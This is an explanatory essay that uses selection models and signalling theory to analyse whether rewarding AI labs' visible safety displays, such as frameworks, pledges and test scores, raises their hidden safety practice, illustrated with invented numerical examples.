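# Selection on displayed rather than actual safety practices among AI labs

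## What separates displayed safety from actual safety at an AI lab?

AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, differ in how much they do to keep those systems from causing harm. Some of this work is public, including mission statements, research papers, test results and frontier safety frameworks, which set out how a lab will test its strongest models and what it will do if one proves dangerous. Much of the rest is hidden from outsiders. People who want to fund, work for or buy from a careful lab therefore have to judge mostly by the public work, which a lab can do well even if it neglects the rest.

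Suppose two labs publish nearly identical safety frameworks. Each promises to test every new model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and to hold back any model that fails. At the first lab, testers get six weeks with the finished model, and the chief executive has already delayed one launch on their advice. At the second, they get four days with an unfinished version, and the lab set the launch date before testing began. An investor who can fund only one of them reads both frameworks, meets both chief executives and finds no difference. If the second lab releases its model sooner and earns more in the meantime, the investor may well choose it, and may believe that it is safe.

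*Displayed safety* is everything that the investor could see: statements, frameworks, pledges, test scores, governance structures and reputation. *Actual safety practice* is what a lab does to reduce risk, whether or not outsiders can see it, such as devoting staff and computing power to safety, running tests properly, delaying releases and fixing faults. The two overlap, since a lab that publishes an honest account of a failed test is doing both. Even careful practice does not guarantee a safe result, because nobody yet has a dependable method for making very capable systems safe.

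The investor is a *receiver*, meaning anyone who acts on displayed safety and can reward it. Employees, customers and regulators are receivers too. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) treats a wider group of companies, individual workers, governments, universities and think tanks as one system in which signals travel in several directions. Calls for transparency go to the companies, and the companies' visible outputs go back. *Selection* happens when a trait helps some labs gain capital, staff, customers or legal permission faster than others, so that the trait becomes more common or more powerful. In the example, the investor's cheque is a small act of selection that favours a good document combined with an early launch.

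### The labs that began with safety

The problem is especially acute for labs whose founders gave safety as a main reason for starting them. OpenAI, founded in 2015, is the oldest well-known example. The columnist Matt Levine joked that its founders wanted to build artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of what human minds can) safely and away from commercial pressure, and that OpenAI now periodically gives rise to a new firm that wants to do the same away from the commercial pressure at OpenAI (quoted in Willison, 2024). Anthropic is one such firm. The siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI in 2021 to form it, according to *The OpenAI mafia*, a press list of companies started by former OpenAI staff. The Verge, citing the Financial Times, reports that the founders left because they thought OpenAI was straying from its mission and had become too commercial after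 a $1 billion deal with Microsoft. In June 2024 Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, announced Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, who had worked on AI at Apple (Hetzner, 2024).

Newer ventures look less alike. RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, is a nonprofit that researchers from cryptography and other fields founded to work out safety guarantees before anyone builds the systems, though whether it counts as a lab is debatable. In August 2026, former Google researchers were planning a hybrid of AI and people to prevent rogue models, according to Bloomberg's *Former Google Researchers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid to Prevent Rogue Models* (2026), in response to the common practice of having one AI oversee another. Many spin-offs make no claim about safety. Two researchers who left Anthropic started Mirendil,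 which The Decoder places among the "neo-labs", young companies that specialise in an area like office productivity or look for a new approach to building AI. An outsider can therefore learn something from a founding story about safety, since not every founder offers one, but can't use it to tell the safety-founded labs apart.

### Why practice is hard to see

Secrecy is the obvious reason that displayed and actual safety can differ. A lab's methods are valuable to its rivals, and some test results would help the people the tests are meant to guard against. Safe Superintelligence is the extreme case. *Nvidia's $5 Billion Bet on Ilya Sutskever* (Chen, 2026) describes two years in which the company said almost nothing, published no model and sold no product. Nvidia, the chipmaker, then reportedly invested $5 billion after a rare look inside. According to the company, the money would let it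 increase its computing power tenfold within twelve months (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). By late August the lab had raised $7 billion, and its first product was still a rumour (Globes, 2026, *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model*). An investor with enough money can evidently see inside the lab. But a chip supplier has more reason to ask whether the research works than whether the testing is careful, and ordinary customers and job applicants don't get to look inside.

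Watching a lab for years does not reveal much either, because the disasters that matter most are rare. Suppose a careful lab runs a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year and a careless one runs 5 per cent. The probability of getting through five years without a catastrophe is 0.99⁵, or about 0.95, for the careful lab and 0.95⁵, or about 0.77, for the careless one. An investor who began at even odds that a lab was the careful one, and then saw five years without a catastrophe, should now put the chance at 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.77), or about 55 per cent. After ten such years it would be 60 per cent. Even a decade, which is a very long time in this industry, provides only weak evidence of a fivefold difference in risk. Near misses and small failures would be more informative, but the lab is usually the first to know of them and often decides who else hears about them.

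RESI's founders point out that testing and red-teaming (paying people to attack a system to find its faults) are crucial for finding failures but cannot establish that important kinds of failure are absent. This limit applies to the lab's own staff as much as to outsiders.

For investors and customers, an AI lab's safety is what economists call a *credence good*, meaning they cannot judge its quality even after paying for it. Car repair is the usual example, because the owner can tell that the car runs but never learns whether it needed the new part. A company that pays for an AI model finds out within days whether the model writes decent code, but never whether the lab ran its weapons tests properly. If the lab did not, the harm will probably fall on somebody else. Safety testing is also harder to check than a car repair, because the car owner can go to another mechanic, while an outside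 expert needs the lab's permission to examine its testing.

### A ladder of observables

Receivers therefore rely on what they can see, some of which deserves more trust than the rest. A sensible way to rank these displays is by how much a careless lab would have to give up to show the same thing. Displays that make a lab lose more when sent falsely than when sent truthfully are called costly signals. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applied this idea to AI in a 2023 brief. The table ranks displays from easiest to hardest to fake.

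| What outsiders see | What showing it costs a careless lab | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Mission statement or company name | Almost nothing | Everything the lab does afterwards |
| Pledge about future conduct | Nothing until the day comes, and the lab can withdraw it before then | Whether the lab would keep it |
| Published safety framework | Some weeks of writing, with rivals' frameworks to copy from | Whether anyone follows it |
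| Fellowships and grants for outside researchers | Little, next to the cost of training a model | How the lab treats its own safety staff |
| Safety scores that the lab reports itself | A favourable choice of tests, or simply a more capable model | Results on the tests it left out |
| In-house safety team | Salaries | The team's computing power and its say over launches |
| Special legal form or independent board | Legal work, and some control on paper | Whether directors would overrule management |
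| Reports of the lab's own failures | Embarrassment, perhaps customers | The failures it did not report |
| Public accounts by staff who leave | The lab cannot write these, though it can discourage them | The view of those who stayed |
| Findings of an outsider with access close to an employee's | The effort of misleading someone who can look around | Whatever the access did not cover |
| Release delayed at a known cost | The revenue of the lost weeks | The reason for the delay |

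This ranking is rough, and people who know the labs well would dispute the middle of it, but the bottom is easier to defend. Safe Superintelligence says on its website that safe superintelligence is "our mission, our name, and our entire product roadmap", and that it will advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. The founders may mean this, but a careless lab could publish the same sentences. A pledge is slightly better evidence of safety, because breaking it in public is awkward. A lab can still withdraw one, though. *'They're playing with our lives'* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic removed from its charter a promise to halt development if it could not control its models' risks.

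Fellowships are weak evidence of a lab's actual safety because they cost little and take place outside the lab. On 6 April 2026 OpenAI announced one for external safety researchers. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) noted that the announcement came hours after a New Yorker investigation reported that the company had dissolved two of its safety teams and dropped safety from the list of its most significant activities in its tax filings. The timing proves little about motive, since such programmes take time to prepare, and the fellows may do excellent work. But anyone who read only the announcement would have come away with a higher opinion of OpenAI's safety, despite that day's unfavourable evidence about its internal teams.

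Test scores look like hard evidence, and the trouble with them is less obvious. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, took the scores of many models on standard ability tests and extracted the one underlying factor that accounts for most of the differences between models, a sort of general capability score. They then checked how closely the results of safety tests followed it. Many followed it closely. On such a test a lab can post a better safety score by training a bigger model, without having done any safety work at all. (A test that does not track capability escapes this problem, so the low rung is unfair to some of them.)

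Some of the stronger evidence about a lab's actual safety comes from people the lab does not fully control. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned and argued in The Atlantic that labs should run like nuclear plants. Someone in that job has seen both what the lab shows the public and at least some of what it does internally. However, people who leave can have grievances, and satisfied colleagues seldom write publicly about testing that is going well.

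A delayed release is the hardest thing on the list to fake because it plainly costs the lab money. The policy writer Dean W. Ball, quoted in Willison's *Quoting Dean W. Ball*, explains that a lab earns back a significant part of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink. Each week a lab delays release to fix a fault therefore takes revenue from that short period.

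When a lab delays a release, outsiders still have to work out why. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the research organisation GovAI, found that labs had delayed or withheld 11 per cent of model releases in the EU, relative to the US, and 7 per cent in the UK, but the researchers had to assess the most likely reason for each. A lab that is waiting for a regulator or has run short of chips has a strong incentive to attribute the delay to caution. Labs also increasingly restrict access to their most capable models over fears of misuse in cybersecurity and biology, according to CSET's *'Too Dangerous to Release' Is Becoming AI's New Normal* (2026), which summarises an article in TIME. These restrictions may be prudent, and they cost the labs sales, but calling a model "too dangerous to release" also advertises how powerful it is.

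### Safetywashing, with and without intent

Critics who think the gap between displayed and actual safety is large tend to call it safetywashing. *Safetywashing* (Scholl, 2022), posted on the forum LessWrong on 1 July 2022, proposed the word by analogy with greenwashing. Its opening example was the oil company Chevron, which spends little on a two-acre butterfly preserve in California and many millions on television advertisements about it. Its AI example was a start-up that planned to train models to operate every kind of software and described this as the "safest path to general intelligence". Scholl hoped that having a name for the practice would make it easier to avoid. The word may be older, since a commenter under the post remembered hearing it often among people working on AI ethics in 2018.

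Lizka Vaintrob reached nearly the same idea independently in *Beware safety-washing*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2023, and found Scholl's post only after drafting her own. *Beware safety-washing* defines the practice as misleading people into thinking that a product is safe or that safety is a big priority for a company. One of its examples is a safety team that the company features in the media but gives little power. One of the several harms Vaintrob lists bears directly on selection: a company that people already approve of as safe has less reason to do the extra work of becoming safe.

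A fair objection to the word "safetywashing" is that it can become a way to insult people who favour a different research programme. Anyone can measure an oil company's emissions, but experts disagree about what making AI safe requires. The objection is strong when a lab is accused of working on the wrong kind of safety, but much weaker when a lab falls short of its own published rules, as the second lab in the example does, because the lab set that standard itself.

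People who use the word also disagree about whether it implies intent. Some take it as an accusation of lying. Others apply it to any safety work distorted by a company's incentives, whatever the people involved believe, and Scholl allowed that earnest people put up some of the hotel signs that ask guests to reuse their towels. Everyone at the second lab could be earnest too. Its policy staff meant what they wrote in the framework in spring. In summer the product team, knowing little about the tests, set a launch date to match a rival's, and the testers did what they could in four days. Over the years, managers may also have promoted people who wrote well-received safety reports ahead of engineers who quietly fixed faults, simply because the managers had heard of the reports.

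Selection can further widen the gap between displayed and actual safety even if no one changes their behavior. If labs differ by accident in how much their displays overstate their safety, and funders favor the labs that look safest, then the labs that grow large will tend to be those whose displays overstate their safety the most.

Deliberate deception and an unplanned gap require different evidence. A deceiver knows the truth, so there may be a memo or a witness, and a law against false statements can apply. An unplanned gap may leave no such memo, and the founders' sincerity, which investors and recruits work hard to gauge, reveals little about the size of the gap. If asked whether the lab follows its framework, the second lab's chief executive would say yes and believe it. The investor would learn more from the launch calendar and the dates on which the testers received the model.

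## When does rewarding visible safety raise hidden safety too?

Rewarding the labs that look safest makes the industry safer only if those labs also tend to be the careful ones, and only if the reward outweighs the disadvantage of being careful. Between 1970 and 1983, biologists worked out how to calculate how strong that tendency has to be for a problem with the same structure, in which natural selection on one trait of an animal also changes other traits linked to it.

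### Price's equation

Suppose an industry consists of two equally large labs. One spends 10 per cent of its computing power on safety and the other 2 per cent, so the average is 6 per cent. Over the next year, the first lab triples in size while the second doubles. The first now makes up 60 per cent of the industry, and the average, weighted by size, has risen to 6.8 per cent, although neither lab has changed the share it spends on safety. If each lab had also cut that share by one percentage point, the average would have fallen to 5.8 per cent.

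George Price, a former Manhattan Project chemist and science journalist who took up evolutionary theory in London, found that any change in an average splits into these two parts. Some members of the population grow faster than others, and the members themselves change. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, writes the result as

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w·Δz)

where z is the trait, z̄ is its average, w is a member's growth divided by the average growth, Δz is the change inside a member, and E means "the average of". Covariance (Cov) measures how far two traits rise and fall together. To get it, multiply each lab's deviation from the average on one trait by its deviation on the other, then average the products. In the example the relative growth rates are 1.2 and 0.8, and the safety shares lie 4 points above and below the average, so the covariance is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. That is exactly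 the rise from 6 to 6.8. The second term is −1.

The proof starts with a lab's new share of the industry, which is its old share times w. The new average is therefore E(w·(z + Δz)). Subtracting the old average, E(z), leaves E(wz) − E(z) + E(w·Δz). Because w averages 1 by definition, E(wz) − E(z) is the covariance of w and z. Biologists call this covariance "selection" and E(w·Δz) "transmission".

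The proof does not depend on genes, and Price (1970), in *Selection and Covariance*, described the work as a treatment of "selection in general". One example is a university course. If students with higher IQs are more likely to pass, the covariance gives the difference in average IQ between those who enrol and those who finish. Price noted that the second term is needed only if the course itself changes anyone's IQ.

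The equation follows from definitions alone, so it cannot predict anything. Critics have compared it to a footballer who plans to win the next match by scoring more goals than the other team. Gardner replies that someone who has never seen football needs to hear exactly that. We use the equation here for a similarly modest purpose. Anyone who believes the market is making AI safer has to mean that careful labs are growing faster than others, that labs are becoming more careful, or both, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

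### Selection on several traits at once

Receivers mostly cannot see practice, so they reward it only through display. Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold published a method for estimating this kind of indirect effect in 1983. Their paper led to what Svensson (2023), in *Phenotypic selection in natural populations*, calls "a cottage industry" of field studies. Researchers measure several traits in each animal, record which animals survive, and fit a regression of survival on all the traits together. Each coefficient estimates how much one trait helps or hurts survival while the others stay fixed. The total change in a trait is its own coefficient times its variance, plus each other trait's coefficient times that trait's covariance with it.

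The direct and total effects can have opposite signs. Holsinger (2017), in *Selection on multiple characters*, reproduces data on 94 bugs collected along Lake Michigan after a storm, 39 of them alive. Other things equal, a bigger thorax helped a bug survive, with a coefficient of +0.58 in standardised units. Yet the survivors' thoraxes were slightly smaller than average, by 0.06 of a standard deviation. Bugs with big thoraxes tended to have long wings (correlation 0.71), and long wings reduced survival, with a coefficient of −0.74. The wings therefore contributed 0.71 × −0.74, or about −0.53, and two other body measurements more than cancelled the rest of the benefit.

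Economists have applied the method to companies. Holm, Andersen and Metcalfe (2016), in *Confounded, augmented and constrained replicator dynamics*, use the term *confounded selection* for when a trait is associated with faster growth but does not become more common. They also point out that firms compete for customers, employees and capital at the same time, and that these markets may reward different traits. An AI lab could easily have a trait that attracts researchers but puts off investors.

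### The condition for practice to rise

For AI labs, let d be a lab's displayed safety and s its actual safety practice, both measured as deviations from the industry average. Suppose that relative growth is

w = 1 + βd − cs

where β is the reward for each unit of display and c is the cost of each unit of practice, such as the revenue that a lab loses by testing for longer. Putting this into the selection term gives the change in average practice:

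Δs̄ = Cov(w, s) = β·Cov(d, s) − c·Var(s)

Practice therefore rises when β·Cov(d, s)/Var(s) is greater than c, where β is the reward for display and c is the cost of practice. The ratio Cov(d, s)/Var(s) is the slope of the straight line that best predicts a lab's display from its practice. It measures how much more safety a lab displays, on average, for each extra unit it practises.

This example uses invented numbers to show how much depends on the slope. Both traits have a variance of 1, with β = 0.3 and c = 0.1. The table divides twenty labs into four types, each one unit above or below average on each trait.

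| Type of lab | Relative growth | Labs of this type when Cov(d, s) = 0.8 | Labs of this type when Cov(d, s) = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good display, good practice | 1.2 | 9 | 6 |
| Poor display, poor practice | 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| Good display, poor practice | 1.4 | 1 | 4 |
| Poor display, good practice | 0.6 | 1 | 4 |

With a covariance of 0.8, average practice changes by 0.3 × 0.8 − 0.1 = +0.14, and the share of labs with good practice rises from 50 to 57 per cent. With a covariance of 0.2, the change is 0.3 × 0.2 − 0.1 = −0.04, and the share falls from 50 to 48 per cent. Average practice stays the same when the covariance is one third. Receivers reward display equally in both industries, but in the second the reward doesn't make up for what labs lose by being careful.

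Average displayed safety rises in both industries. By the same method, the change is β·Var(d) − c·Cov(d, s), which is +0.22 in the first industry and +0.28 in the second. Someone who tracked only frameworks and pledges would see faster progress in the second industry, the one getting less safe.

Rewarding displayed safety can still raise hidden safety when the display contains random error. If every lab's display equals its practice plus some luck, the slope is still 1, and the reward of 0.3 exceeds the cost of 0.1. Luck helps some labs and hurts others, but safer practice is still favoured on average. However, receivers who notice the noise may pay less attention to display, which lowers β. A more serious problem arises when careless labs can display about as much safety as careful ones, because the slope then falls towards zero.

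The condition also has to hold in every round, and selection alone can make it fail. In the first industry, the one lab with a good display and poor practice grows faster than labs of any other type. If all four types keep growing at the same rates relative to one another, the careful labs' share rises from 50 to 73 per cent over six rounds, then falls below half by the fifteenth, even though no lab has changed its behaviour. The decline would come sooner if labs responded to the reward by polishing their displays.

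So far the second term of Price's equation has been zero. Suppose instead that every lab's practice falls by 0.2, perhaps because all of them are rushing to match a rival's launch. The total change in the first industry becomes 0.14 − 0.2 = −0.06. Careful labs are still gaining on careless ones, but the industry as a whole becomes less careful because the drop in every lab's standards outweighs that gain.

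A change inside a lab may result from selection one level down, among its teams and employees. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) gives a multilevel Price equation for companies that use AI, with one term for competition between groups and further terms for the people and AI systems within them. The covariance condition also applies at that lower level, for instance when a lab chooses which safety staff to promote.

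### Bad science without bad scientists

The best-known model of this process concerns university research. Hiring committees can count a scientist's publications in a minute, but judging how rigorous the work is takes days. In *The natural selection of bad science*, Smaldino and McElreath (2016) simulated 100 research groups to see what happens when only the count matters. They assumed that every scientist was honest and that nobody adjusted their methods to get ahead.

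Each simulated group has a level of effort between 1 and 100, starting at 75. More effort means fewer false positives (results that support a false hypothesis) but also fewer studies. One hypothesis in ten is true, and journals publish tests of new hypotheses only if the results are positive. After each round, one of the older groups closes. The computer then picks ten groups at random, and the one with the best publication record founds a new group, which inherits its effort level with an occasional small random change. Smaldino and McElreath ran the simulation fifty times, for a million rounds each.

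Effort collapsed because groups that made less effort published more. By the model's formulas, a group at the starting effort begins a study in about 63 per cent of rounds, and 12.5 per cent of its studies come out positive. A group at the minimum effort begins a study every round, and 68 per cent come out positive because it so often mistakes false hypotheses for true ones. It therefore publishes almost nine times as much. The share of published findings that are false rises from 36 per cent at the start to 88 per cent at the end.

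Effort fell to the minimum even in runs where groups also repeated one another's studies and a group whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times what the finding had earned. Making half of all studies replications only slowed the decline. With enough replication, careful groups did better on average than sloppy ones. But a few sloppy groups always escaped punishment and had the best records of all, and the groups with the best records founded the next generation. The result bears on AI because investors also pay disproportionately for the front-runner.

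The simulation contained a bug. *Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues, 2023) describes how a programmer rebuilt it from the written description without looking at the original code, and got the same results except in the runs where groups could change how often they replicated. In the corrected version, groups replicated more and more, until after roughly 730,000 rounds they did almost nothing else. They did it carelessly, because a careless replication was quick to do and certain to be published. Once effort had fallen far enough, careless new findings earned more credit and replication declined again. Smaldino and McElreath (2023) published a formal correction, and their main conclusion stands. The corrected result is, if anything, more discouraging, because replication, the proposed remedy, spread in its lowest-effort form as soon as it earned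 credit.

Evidence from real science is consistent with selection but doesn't prove it. Smaldino and McElreath gathered 44 reviews of statistical power, a study's chance of detecting an effect that exists, in social and behavioural research published between 1960 and 2011. Average power to detect small effects was 0.24 and showed no upward trend, even though researchers had called for improvement in well-known papers for decades. Selection would explain this, but so would misunderstanding of statistics, and both may well contribute.

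The result may not carry straight over to AI labs. In the simulation, rigour directly reduces the output that committees reward, so the slope of display on practice is negative from the start. At an AI lab the slope could well be positive, since a lab that runs more tests has more to publish about them. *The natural selection of good science* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2020) changed this one feature by letting groups use effort to choose better hypotheses, raising the chance that a hypothesis was true from 1 per cent towards 25 per cent. Effort then rose and stayed high, even without replication. When every group got the 25 per cent hypotheses without effort, effort collapsed as before. Rigour lasted in the first case because the rewarded output depended on it. Even then, low effort remained a stable outcome too, and where a field ended up depended on where it began.

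The equivalent for AI would be safety work that customers notice when they use the product, such as testing that also makes a model more dependable at office tasks. Such work lowers c and could even make it negative, in which case labs would profit from doing it even if displaying it brought little reward. Work on rare catastrophes is the hard case, because customers would not notice if a lab skipped it.

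Random audits also helped. Barnett, Zardo and Graves (2018), in *Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research*, added them to the simulation and closed any audited group whose error rate was in the worst third. Auditing 1.94 per cent of papers prevented the collapse in 95 per cent of runs, compared with 0.2 per cent of runs without audits. Most of the benefit came from the assumption that an audited group, along with the groups it had founded or come from, would work harder afterwards. In terms of Price's equation, the audits worked mainly through change within groups, and much less by removing bad ones. The simulation also assumed that auditors could see each group's errors accurately, which nobody can do at an AI lab.

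### Does any of this fit a handful of companies?

A sceptic could accept the mathematics but argue that it applies to organisms and university departments, not to AI labs. There are perhaps half a dozen leading labs. They do not reproduce, their executives change course deliberately, and their growth depends mostly on the capability of their models and the computing power they can buy. Each of these points weakens a different part of the argument.

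Capability is the most serious, because it can outweigh everything else. Suppose it has its own term in the growth formula, with a reward of 0.6, twice the reward for display. The change in average practice then gains an extra 0.6 × Cov(capability, practice), and even a mild link between capability and care can reverse the result. If the most capable labs tend to be a little less careful, with a covariance of −0.3, the first industry's +0.14 becomes −0.04. If they tend to be a little more careful, with a covariance of +0.3, the second industry's −0.04 becomes +0.14. The condition still holds with the extra term included, but anyone who looks only at the reward for display may miss a larger effect. That reward is also hard to measure. Ren, Basart and colleagues found that many safety test scores track general capability, so a lab that seems to prosper because of its safety scores may just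 have the better model.

Price's equation holds exactly even for two labs, but with so few labs the outcome can't be treated as a law. Suppose display and practice are unrelated, and an industry draws six labs at random. Luck alone will push the correlation between the two above the break-even value of one third about a quarter of the time. With a hundred labs, that would almost never happen. A small industry may therefore reward or punish careful labs by chance, and there is no second AI industry to average over. Six companies are also too few for Lande and Arnold's regression with four or five traits, since the margins of error were wide even with 94 bugs.

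The equation can compare the same companies at two dates, as Holm and colleagues do, so labs do not need offspring and loose inheritance matters less than it first appears. But selection can only build on itself if a lab's practice next year resembles its practice this year. Founders and staff who leave to start new labs carry some habits with them, and labs also borrow from rivals. Harré notes that institutions, unlike genes, pass knowledge sideways between organisations as well as down the generations. The more labs borrow and reorganise, the less this year's winners determine next year's practice, and the more of the change appears in the equation's second term.

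The usual first objection is that companies, unlike organisms, make deliberate choices, but those choices can either strengthen or weaken selection. Smaldino and McElreath left strategy out to show that decline does not require it, and they argue that copying successful groups would only speed up the decline. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* concedes that words like "selection" and "fitness" are somewhat metaphorical for companies, and recommends combining the evolutionary view with the strategic one. That seems right for AI labs. Executives who see a rival's polished safety framework win customers can have their own within a month. They can also refuse to follow the incentives. Holm (2014) cites research suggesting that managers of productive firms sometimes pursue goals other than growth, and a lab's founders might accept slower growth to do more testing.

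In the second industry, selection lowers average practice by 0.04, so an improvement of only 0.05 at every lab would make the total change positive. The steady, unstoppable decline that Smaldino and McElreath describe therefore does not carry over to the AI industry, which lacks the many groups, very long run and fixed reward it requires. The condition on β, c and the slope still applies, as does the finding that sincere people can take part in a decline that none of them intended. Because there are so few labs, an observer can also check directly whether each one's practice is getting better or worse from year to year, which would reveal more than any statistic computed across half a dozen companies.

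## What keeps a safety signal honest when careless labs can copy it?

The covariance condition fails once enough careless labs copy the displays of careful ones. Economists began studying this kind of problem in 1970 with used cars, and biologists in 1975 with peacocks' tails.

### Lemons and diplomas

In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof asked what happens when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. The owner of a used car knows whether it is a lemon, American slang for a bad car. Buyers can't tell, so they offer what an average car is worth. That price is too low for the owners of good cars, and many of them keep their cars. The average car still on sale is then worse, so buyers offer less, and more good cars leave the market.

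AI labs could go the same way. Suppose customers would pay 100 for a year's use of a carefully tested model and 60 for a carelessly tested one, and that the two cost 85 and 50 to provide. Half the labs are careful. Customers who can't tell them apart offer the average, 80, so the careful labs lose 5 on every sale. They close or stop testing carefully, and customers then pay 60 for what remains. Every customer would gladly have paid 100 for something that costs 85 to provide, but no lab could prove that it was selling it. (The example flatters customers, who may not value testing at all if most of the harm would fall on others.)

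Michael Spence described one way to keep a signal honest in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). In a simple version of his model, some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others 2, and employers can't tell which are which. A year of education costs the less able workers 1, because they find studying hard, and the more able only 0.5. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least a year and a half of education and 1 to everyone else. The less able would have to spend 1.5 to raise their wage by 1, so they don't enrol, while the more able gain by spending 0.75 for the same raise. Education separates the two groups even if it teaches nobody anything useful. If employers asked for only half a year, everyone would enrol, and employers would learn nothing from a diploma.

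In 1975 the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed a similar idea, the handicap principle. A weak peacock with a long tail would probably be eaten, so peahens can trust a long tail as a sign of strength. In 1990 Alan Grafen proved mathematically that such honesty can be stable. Quanta Magazine's *Hunger Game* (2013) describes how biologists then came to assume that every honest signal must handicap the signaller, and often failed to find the handicap. In most bird species, for example, chicks lose very little by begging their parents for food. Carl Bergstrom and colleagues pointed out in 1997 that a signal burdensome enough to guarantee honesty can leave both sides worse off than if nobody had signalled.

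Számadó, Zachar and colleagues argue in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* (2023) that the assumption about expense was a mistake. Grafen's proof required each extra bit of tail to cost weak males more than strong ones, but it did not require a high cost for strong males. Számadó and colleagues worked out the full set of cost functions that keep signals honest and found that an honest signaller's own cost can be positive, zero or even negative. A negative cost means that the signal benefits the sender whether or not anyone responds. István Zachar told HUN-REN, a Hungarian research network, that the question is what faking the signal would cost this particular sender, given what else it could have done.

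A large donation to university safety research would therefore be a poor signal, even though it is expensive. It costs careless and careful labs the same amount, so an outsider learns mainly that the donor is rich. Letting outside engineers read the lab's internal fault reports is a better signal. A careful lab loses little and may get useful advice, while a careless lab could lose its customers.

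### What a false display has to cost

Suppose that being believed safe is worth B to a lab, in extra investment, sales and recruits. Making the display costs 1, whether it is true or false. Outsiders catch a false display with probability p, and the lab then pays a penalty of 30, which might be a fine or a set of cancelled contracts. A careless lab that fakes the display can expect to gain

B − 1 − 30p

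and a lab that stays silent gains nothing. Faking therefore stops paying when 30p is greater than B − 1. With B = 10, outsiders have to catch more than 30 per cent of false displays. With B = 40 they would have to catch 130 per cent, which is impossible. Even a lab that was certain of exposure would come out 9 ahead.

This calculation assumes that a lab caught making a false display keeps what it gained from it. That is often realistic, because by the time the lab is caught, it has already spent the investors' money and trained its next model. The table shows how often outsiders would have to catch false displays under this rule and under two stricter ones.

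| Value of being believed safe (B) | Fixed penalty of 30 | Penalty of 30, and the lab also loses B | Penalty of three times B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 23% | 30% |
| 20 | 63% | 38% | 32% |
| 40 | Impossible | 56% | 33% |
| 400 | Impossible | 93% | 33% |

Taking back the prize lowers the necessary detection rate a good deal, but the rate still climbs towards certainty as the prize grows. Only a penalty that grows in proportion to the prize keeps the rate steady. Such a penalty may be hard to arrange, because a lab can't pay more than it owns and the leading labs are competing for a prize that some of their founders think has no upper limit. Audits could raise p, but on the bottom row a fixed penalty of 30 would fail even if the auditors missed nothing.

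Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, study a harder version of the same problem: how the United States could convince rival states that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. An aggressive country gains more from being believed than a restrained one, because it can also attack later, so it will make any upfront sacrifice that a restrained country would. A promise therefore distinguishes the two only if a country that broke it would lose more than it gained. Patell and Guest add two complications that also apply to labs. A country or lab that becomes powerful enough may no longer care about punishment, as when customers depend on a lab too heavily to leave it. The people in charge can also change, and a promise that one set of managers made sincerely binds their successors only as far as breaking it would hurt.

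Outsiders also have to avoid penalising careful labs. If they wrongly accuse a careful lab with probability q and the penalty is 30, the lab's expected gain from displaying falls to B − 1 − 30q. Suppose the prize is 40, the penalty is 120, and outsiders catch 40 per cent of careless labs but also accuse 35 per cent of careful ones. Careless labs can then expect to lose 9 by displaying and careful labs 3, so neither will display. A heavier penalty would increase both losses. At this penalty, outsiders would have to get better at telling the two kinds of lab apart before careful labs could expect to gain by displaying.

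### Higher stakes, muddier displays

So far the labs have differed in only one way. In practice they also differ in how good they are at looking safe. Some employ former journalists and officials who know exactly what a regulator wants to read, and some have engineers who know which tests the graders use. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, built a model around this second difference. Each person or firm has a *natural action*, which is what it would do if nobody were watching, and a *gaming ability*, which determines how cheaply it can push its visible behaviour above that level. In the simplest version,

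display = natural action + stakes × gaming ability

Spence's solution fails here because a high display can come from a careful lab or from a careless one that is good at gaming. As the stakes rise, the display depends more on gaming ability and tells observers less about a lab's actual practice. Suppose actual practice and gaming ability vary equally across labs and are unrelated. Practice then accounts for 80 per cent of the variation in display when the stakes are 0.5, half when they are 1, a fifth at 2 and a tenth at 3.

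In this example, careful labs still display more on average however high the stakes go, so rewarding display would still favour them somewhat. The situation is worse if careless labs tend to be better at gaming the signal, perhaps because they spend on presentation what they save on testing. If practice and gaming ability have a correlation of −0.5, stakes of 2 are enough to remove the correlation between display and practice. At higher stakes, the labs that look safest are on average the least careful. Frankel and Kartik (2020) note the same reversal in slides on their later work.

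Frankel and Kartik found that showing people's actions to more observers can also leave the existing observers less well informed. Labs have little reason to game a safety index that only researchers read. Once investors and government buyers start to use it, labs will work harder to raise their scores, and the researchers will learn less from the index than before.

One remedy is for receivers to react less to a signal than the evidence seems to justify. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, illustrate this with a decision-maker who starts by giving a measure a full weight of 1. People start gaming the measure, so the decision-maker lowers the weight until it settles at 0.7, which is exactly what the gamed data justify. The decision-maker would judge people more accurately with a weight of 0.6, because people would game the measure less. But staying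 at 0.6 is difficult, because the improved data would then justify a weight of about 0.75.

Competing receivers can't easily do this. A bank that pays less attention to credit scores than its rivals do will make worse loans at the current level of gaming, and it is too small to change that level alone. The same goes for an investor who discounts safety displays. A government that buys a lot of AI, or a group of funders acting together, might manage it. The advice also depends on every response to the measure being pure gaming. If some of the response is useful work, as Frankel and Kartik acknowledge, the measure deserves more weight.

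### Improvement or gaming?

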